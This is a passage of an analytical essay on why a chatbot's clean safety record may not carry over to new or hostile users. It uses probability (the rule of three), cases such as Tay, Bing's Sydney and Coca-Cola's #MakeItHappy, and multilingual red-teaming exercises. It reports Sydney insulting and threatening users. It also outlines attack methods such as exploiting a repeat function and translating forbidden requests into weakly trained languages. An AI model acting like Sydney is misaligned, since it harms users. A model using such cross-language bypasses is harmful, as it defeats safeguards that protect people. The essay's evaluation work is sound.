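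Even a trial that finds the weakness can give a reassuring result. Suppose one of the 100 testers stumbles on it, gets one awful reply and moves on. That is one bad reply in 5,000, or 0.02 percent, which would easily meet the target of 99 percent safe replies that Scatter Lab later set for Luda 2.0. If the crowd of 1,000 finds the same weakness and shares it, about 40,000 of its 50,000 attempts, or 80 percent, can produce bad replies. The trial's average is accurate for people who don't talk to each other but is almost no help in predicting what happens when people do.

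Adding testers would make a discovery more likely, but it wouldn't solve this problem as long as each tester works alone and the company looks mainly at the average. A trial would resemble the real threat more closely if testers could read and copy each other's discoveries and were rewarded for getting the worst reply. The company would also have to assume that everyone will soon know any method that works once.

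## When does a safe record carry over to new users?

A company that relies on an old safety record when it opens a chatbot to new users assumes that they will send much the same messages as the old users did. If they don't, ten million conversations without a failure can be weaker evidence of safety than five thousand with people like the new users. Probability theory shows why, and when the old record would still apply.

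### The failure rate as a sum

Imagine sorting all conversations with a chatbot into kinds, such as greetings, complaints about a boss or requests to repeat a sentence. Let $p_i$ be the share of conversations that are of kind $i$, and let $f_i$ be the share of those in which the bot fails. The overall failure rate is then

$$r=\sum_i p_i f_i.$$

The users determine $p_i$ and the program determines $f_i$. With only two kinds, ordinary and hostile, this is the formula used earlier for $r$.

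If conversations are independent, the chance that $n$ of them contain no failure is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn},$$

which falls to 5 percent when $rn$ is about 3. Any rate above $3/n$ would therefore have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $n$ clean conversations, one can put the failure rate below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. For ten million clean conversations, the limit is one failure in about 3.3 million.

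That is very safe for the population that had those conversations. But $r$ depends on the shares $p_i$, so the limit doesn't apply to people who ask for different things.

Suppose the bot fails 90 percent of the time on one kind of request, which appears in one in 100 million conversations with the first population and one in 1,000 with the second. Ten million conversations with the first population would contain 0.1 such requests on average, so there is about a 90 percent chance that they contain none. In 100,000 conversations, the new users would make the request about 100 times, and the bot would fail about 90 times. That failure rate of 0.09 percent is 3,000 times the limit the operator calculated from the old record, even though the bot is the same and the calculation was correct.

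### Hostile users change the mix

The example assumes that the new users keep sending the same mix of requests. Hostile users instead drop requests that fail and repeat those that work, and they adapt faster if they share results.

Suppose that 5 percent of the new conversations are hostile and that one hostile conversation in 50 uses the weak request, which gives the same one in 1,000 overall. If all the hostile users then switch to that request, it alone produces a failure rate of

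$$0.05\times 0.9=4.5\%,$$

or 4,500 failures in 100,000 conversations instead of 90, without a single additional hostile user.

The failure rate under attack therefore starts near the average of $f_i$ over the requests that hostile users first try, and moves towards the highest $f_i$ they can find. The operator's record is an estimate of an average, so it gives little information about the highest $f_i$, which may belong to a request that nobody has made yet.

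For the same reason, a record can mislead even when it includes the users who later cause the failure. At its average rate, Tay would have sent about 35,000 tweets in the nearly six hours between the first 4chan thread about it and the discovery of its repeat function. As far as the threads show, nobody used the function in that time. Someone who counted only dictated posts as failures would have seen none from the people who were about to break the bot, and would have used the rule of three to put the failure rate below one in 11,000.

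### When the record does hold

There is an exact condition under which a record carries over. Let $p'_i$ be the shares in the new population. Suppose that the program is the same and that no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common as before, so that $p'_i \le c\,p_i$ for every $i$. Then

$$r'=\sum_i p'_i f_i \;\le\; c\sum_i p_i f_i = c\,r,$$

and $n$ clean conversations put the new rate $r'$ below $3c/n$.

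If the new users send no kind of request more than ten times as often as the old ones did, ten million clean conversations still put the failure rate below three in a million. A company that extends a service from one city to the next may well meet this condition. In the worked example, however, $c$ is 100,000, so the limit is 3 percent, which is valid but too high to be useful. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the operator would need three billion clean conversations. If the new users make even one kind of request that the old users never made, no value of $c$ is large enough, and the record puts no limit on the failure rate.

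A safe record carries over only if the program keeps the same data, language, functions and instructions. Grok's behaviour changed within days when xAI edited its instructions. XiaoIce and Tay spoke different languages and may have shared little code, so their $f_i$ probably differed too. XiaoIce's record would therefore not have carried over to Tay automatically, even if Americans had behaved exactly like XiaoIce's users.

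Somebody also has to notice the failures. If only a share $d$ of them become known, a record of no known failures in $n$ conversations puts the failure rate below $3/(dn)$. XiaoIce's users may have published as few as one conversation in 1,700. If people publish bad conversations about as readily as good ones, ten million conversations without a public failure count as only about 5,900 checked conversations, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 3.3 million to one in 2,000. The people judging the chatbot's replies in the new setting must also object to the same things as those who judged them before. It was doubtful that people in China and the United States did, at least on politics.

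Conversations are rarely independent either, because regular users tend to talk about the same things. Ten million conversations from 20,000 people who never vary their habits are closer to 20,000 observations, which makes the limit about one in 6,700.

None of this applies to users who are still looking for a weakness, because their requests tomorrow may differ from today's by any amount. For these users, only failed attacks on the same program are evidence that it is safe.

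### What a long record is still good for

One could reply that most faults are ordinary ones, and that a long record is the best way to find them. I think this is right, and the same arithmetic supports it. If a kind of request makes up a share $p_i$ of the old conversations, then $n$ clean conversations include about $np_i$ clean examples of it, so with 95 percent confidence

$$f_i<\frac{3}{n\,p_i}.$$

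If one conversation in 100 is about a broken heart, ten million clean conversations include 100,000 about broken hearts, and the bot fails in fewer than one in 33,000 of that kind. This limit describes only how the bot handles such conversations, so it holds for new users however often they talk about broken hearts, as long as they do so in roughly the same way. For the weak request in the worked example, $np_i$ is 0.1, so the formula gives a limit of 3,000 percent, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent.

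A long record is therefore good evidence of how a bot handles things people do often. It can show whether the bot loses track of a long conversation or gives an absurd answer to a common question.

A safe record can also be evidence about attacks, if the operator counts them. Suppose one in 10,000 of those ten million conversations was a serious attack by a particular method, and every attack failed. Those 1,000 failed attacks would put the method's success rate below 0.3 percent.

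### Which record would have served Tay better?

In the worked example, the chance of at least one failure is 99 percent in 5,000 conversations with the new users, but 9 percent in ten million with the old users. For Tay, a short record of how Americans treat automated accounts would have been more useful than XiaoIce's years in China. Several American cases from before March 2016, including one of Microsoft's own, were closer to that kind of record.

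Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) invited parents and children to chat with an automated Santa Claus on the company's messaging service. Microsoft reactivated the bot in early December 2007. A reader of The Register, a British technology news site, then reported that the bot had brought up oral sex while chatting with the reader's underage nieces about eating pizza. *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (Mintz, 2007) describes how a writer at the site got the same result by repeatedly inviting Santa to eat pizza. Microsoft removed the language from the bot's script but was not completely satisfied and discontinued the bot, according to the statement in CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*.

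Adam Sohn, a Microsoft spokesman, blamed someone "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". That fairly describes the writer, but not children chatting about pizza. Sohn also said that Microsoft hadn't known the line was in the code. Santa's reply ended by asking to talk about something else, so it looks like a stock answer for users who bring up sex. The program seems to have sent it to the wrong people.

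Mintz mentions no trouble during Santa's first season. If there was none, Santa's clean record didn't last even though the service and persona stayed the same.

In November 2014, the New England Patriots, an American football team, celebrated reaching a million Twitter followers. A program thanked everyone who retweeted the announcement with a picture of a team jersey that had the person's username on the back. One of the usernames was racist. Beck, in *Patriots’ #1MillionPatriots Twitter Celebration Interrupted By A Racist Troll*, reports that the tweet showing it stayed up for more than an hour, but Associated Press' *Patriots apologize after thanking racist tweeter* says it was deleted quickly. The team switched the program off and said that a filtering system had failed.

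Coca-Cola's campaign in February 2015 is the closest precedent for Tay's repeat function. When people marked a nasty tweet with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, a program turned its words into a cute picture and published it on Coca-Cola's account. Gayle (2015), in *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt*, reports that the media company Gawker noticed a picture of a mouse made from a white nationalist slogan. Gawker then used a bot to feed the program lines from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which Coca-Cola's account published as pictures. Coca-Cola ended the campaign after three days and called Gawker's bot a "perfect example" of the negativity it had wanted to address.

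The Patriots and Coca-Cola had each used a program that published strangers' text under the organization's name. The programs reproduced nearly anything, so $f_i$ was high, and one username or one newsroom was enough to cause a scandal.

NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*, a Washington Post article from the week of Tay's failure, describes a bot that learned from its users. In 2014 Anthony Garvan made Bot or Not?, a game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" and the bot answered with a racist slur. A handful of people had worked out that it reused what players typed and had sent it many racist messages.

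This is the best precedent for the view that Tay learned hatred from its users. But Garvan did not write publicly about it until 24 March 2016, the day after Tay's launch, so Microsoft probably couldn't have learned from it. The article also mentions that IBM's Watson picked up swear words and slurs around 2011, after a researcher fed it the whole of Urban Dictionary, a slang website. Watson's problem came from its data rather than from hostile users.

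We can't tell from these cases how often automated accounts go wrong, because journalists have no reason to write about promotions that end without incident. But Microsoft hardly needed to know the rate to foresee the abuse, since one trial would have shown that Tay repeated anything, and Coca-Cola's experience showed that somebody would exploit that. Other chatbot designers criticized Tay's makers at the time for failing to anticipate it, according to Santa Clara University's essay.

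### Sydney's year without complaints

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a preview of a new version of its search engine Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI technology. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Within days it had insulted and threatened users, and it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him.

On 19 February, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". He added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He was appealing to Sydney's safe record, and nobody at Microsoft is known to have made a similar appeal about XiaoIce and Tay.

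It was also wrong, because on 23 November 2022 a user in India had written on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another user wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

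Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies in the forum post were authentic, but their date is a good reason to believe them. The user posted them a week before the release of ChatGPT and more than two months before the release of the new Bing. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found in them all the same misbehaviour that people encountered in February, including the arguing and a fixation on a made-up battle. Someone inventing the exchange would have had to guess this in advance.

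Microsoft told Matsakis it began testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* reports that the test also covered Indonesia. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies going back to November. If so, some people at Microsoft knew about the problem while Parakhin was saying nobody had complained.

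How much Microsoft could have learned from the Indian test depends on which model the company tested, and its account of this changed. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022. According to the New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he also said that the companies' joint safety board had not approved the test and learned of it from reports that Bing was acting strangely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

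A New Yorker article of April 2026, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI #16*, says that Microsoft gave people in India an early form of ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety review. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) adds that Microsoft then confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. If this is right, the Indian users who complained in November 2022 were probably talking to an early form of the model that Americans used the following February. But older models would have been in use for most of the time since 2020, so even a perfectly clean record from those years would have been weak evidence about the new one.

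Sydney is in a way the reverse of Tay. Its hostility appeared when Microsoft tried the bot on users in India, and appeared again with American users. The user in India who encountered it doesn't seem to have been attacking the bot, and the hostility didn't depend on anything specific to American users.

Failures tend to carry over to new users more easily than safety does. One hostile reply proves that $f_i$ is above zero for something a person typed, and it can recur whenever new users type something similar, unless the developers have fixed it. A clean record doesn't show how the chatbot would reply to things people didn't type.

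Microsoft's figures after the launch again mostly measured whether people liked the bot. Bloomberg reports that 77 percent of users approved of its answers in the first week, when testers in more than 169 countries were trying it. Microsoft then blamed long conversations for confusing the model and limited them to five turns, although XiaoIce's makers had been proud that its conversations averaged 23.

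### Releasing a chatbot country by country

Sydney's years in India and Indonesia were in effect a staged release, in which a company opens a product to one country before others. At the worked example's failure rate of 0.09 percent, the first 1,000 conversations in a new country would have a 59 percent chance of including a failure. If one appeared, the company could stop the release after a few bad replies instead of thousands.

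This works only if somebody reads the complaints and knows which product they are about. Microsoft received the warning from India, but the representative who got it could not understand it.

Early users may also differ from later ones within the same country. A quiet test attracts few journalists and probably no hostile message boards, whereas a launch with worldwide publicity attracts both. Such publicity therefore changes the user population about as much as launching in another country can, and no earlier stage can fully imitate its effect.

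Releasing a system one country at a time also determines who encounters its faults first. According to Madhyamam, people in India used GPT-4 through Bing without knowing it. They could hardly have agreed to be test users, and the company still missed much of what it could have learned from them.

### Testing in other languages and cultures

Developers and governments now also test language models for users in particular countries. One method is red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail so that its makers can correct it.

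Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a regional challenge of this kind in late 2024 with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes tests of four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Participants looked for cultural stereotypes that appear in everyday use, in English and in a regional language. Fifty-four experts in linguistics, sociology and culture from nine countries took part in person, and more than 300 people from seven countries took part online.

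IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting people in each country so that the threshold for "harmful" fits local expectations. Before the challenge, participants helped name the three most important bias concerns in each of the nine countries. Such consultation addresses the risk that an operator will judge new users' complaints by the old users' standards.

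Campaign Asia reports that 86.1 percent of the biased replies needed only a single prompt. Such replies don't take a skilled attacker to produce, so ordinary users would probably encounter them soon after a release. Nearly 70 percent of the biased replies were in regional languages, but this doesn't show that the models failed more often in those languages. If participants also made nearly 70 percent of their attempts in regional languages, the failure rate was the same in English.

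The next round tested AI apps for leaks of private data instead of stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA spokesperson warns that safeguards that look robust in English can fail when users switch languages or scripts, or use regional slang.

National AI safety institutes have jointly tested models in more languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, and produced 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), also lists participants from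 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea.

The prompts covered five categories of harm. If the institutes had spread them evenly, each language would have had about 600 prompts, or about 120 per category. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 120 could still fail on as many as one such prompt in 40. A test of this size can find large weaknesses in a language, but it cannot show that failures are rare.

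The institutes also compared human judgements with those of an automated judge, a second language model that decides whether a reply is safe. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that the judgements differed considerably in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. If an automated judge misses failures, a safety record based on its counts makes the model look safer than it is, just as XiaoIce looked safer because most of its conversations stayed private.

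A later joint exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that safeguards were marginally stronger in English, with a pass rate of about 40 percent, though English did no better than other languages in some comparisons and worse in others. For one of the models, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57 percent. The dataset was small, but the agents failed most of the English tests, so they had no safe English record to carry over.

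The Frontier Model Forum also lists attacks that exploit differences between languages. A user may mix two languages in one message, write one language in the script of another, or translate a forbidden request into a language in which the model had less safety training. Language barriers now offer less protection than they did in 2016, when a trick posted on an English-language board was of little use to people who spoke only Chinese. A hostile user anywhere can now machine-translate a request, so weak safety training in one language puts the model's operator at risk in every country, even where nobody speaks that language.

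### Do such tests predict failures after release?

The Singapore challenges and the joint exercises measured replies to prompts that experts or volunteers had chosen, so they estimate $f_i$ for those kinds of request. They are not designed to estimate $p_i$, the share of conversations in which real users will make each request, or how fast that share will grow once a method spreads.

To show that the tests predict failures, researchers would have to score several models in each language before release, then count failures among real users in the same languages by the same standard. A useful test should rank the models and languages in roughly the same order as the failures among real users. No public study seems to have done this, although the companies have the necessary logs.

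Such a study would also be hard to interpret. If a test exposes a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, users never see the failure, and the test looks like a false alarm. Researchers could avoid this by asking developers not to act on some of the results until after the release, but few companies would want to leave a known, serious weakness in place for an experiment. Delaying repairs would be easier for minor faults, such as a clumsy stereotype, that can wait a few weeks.
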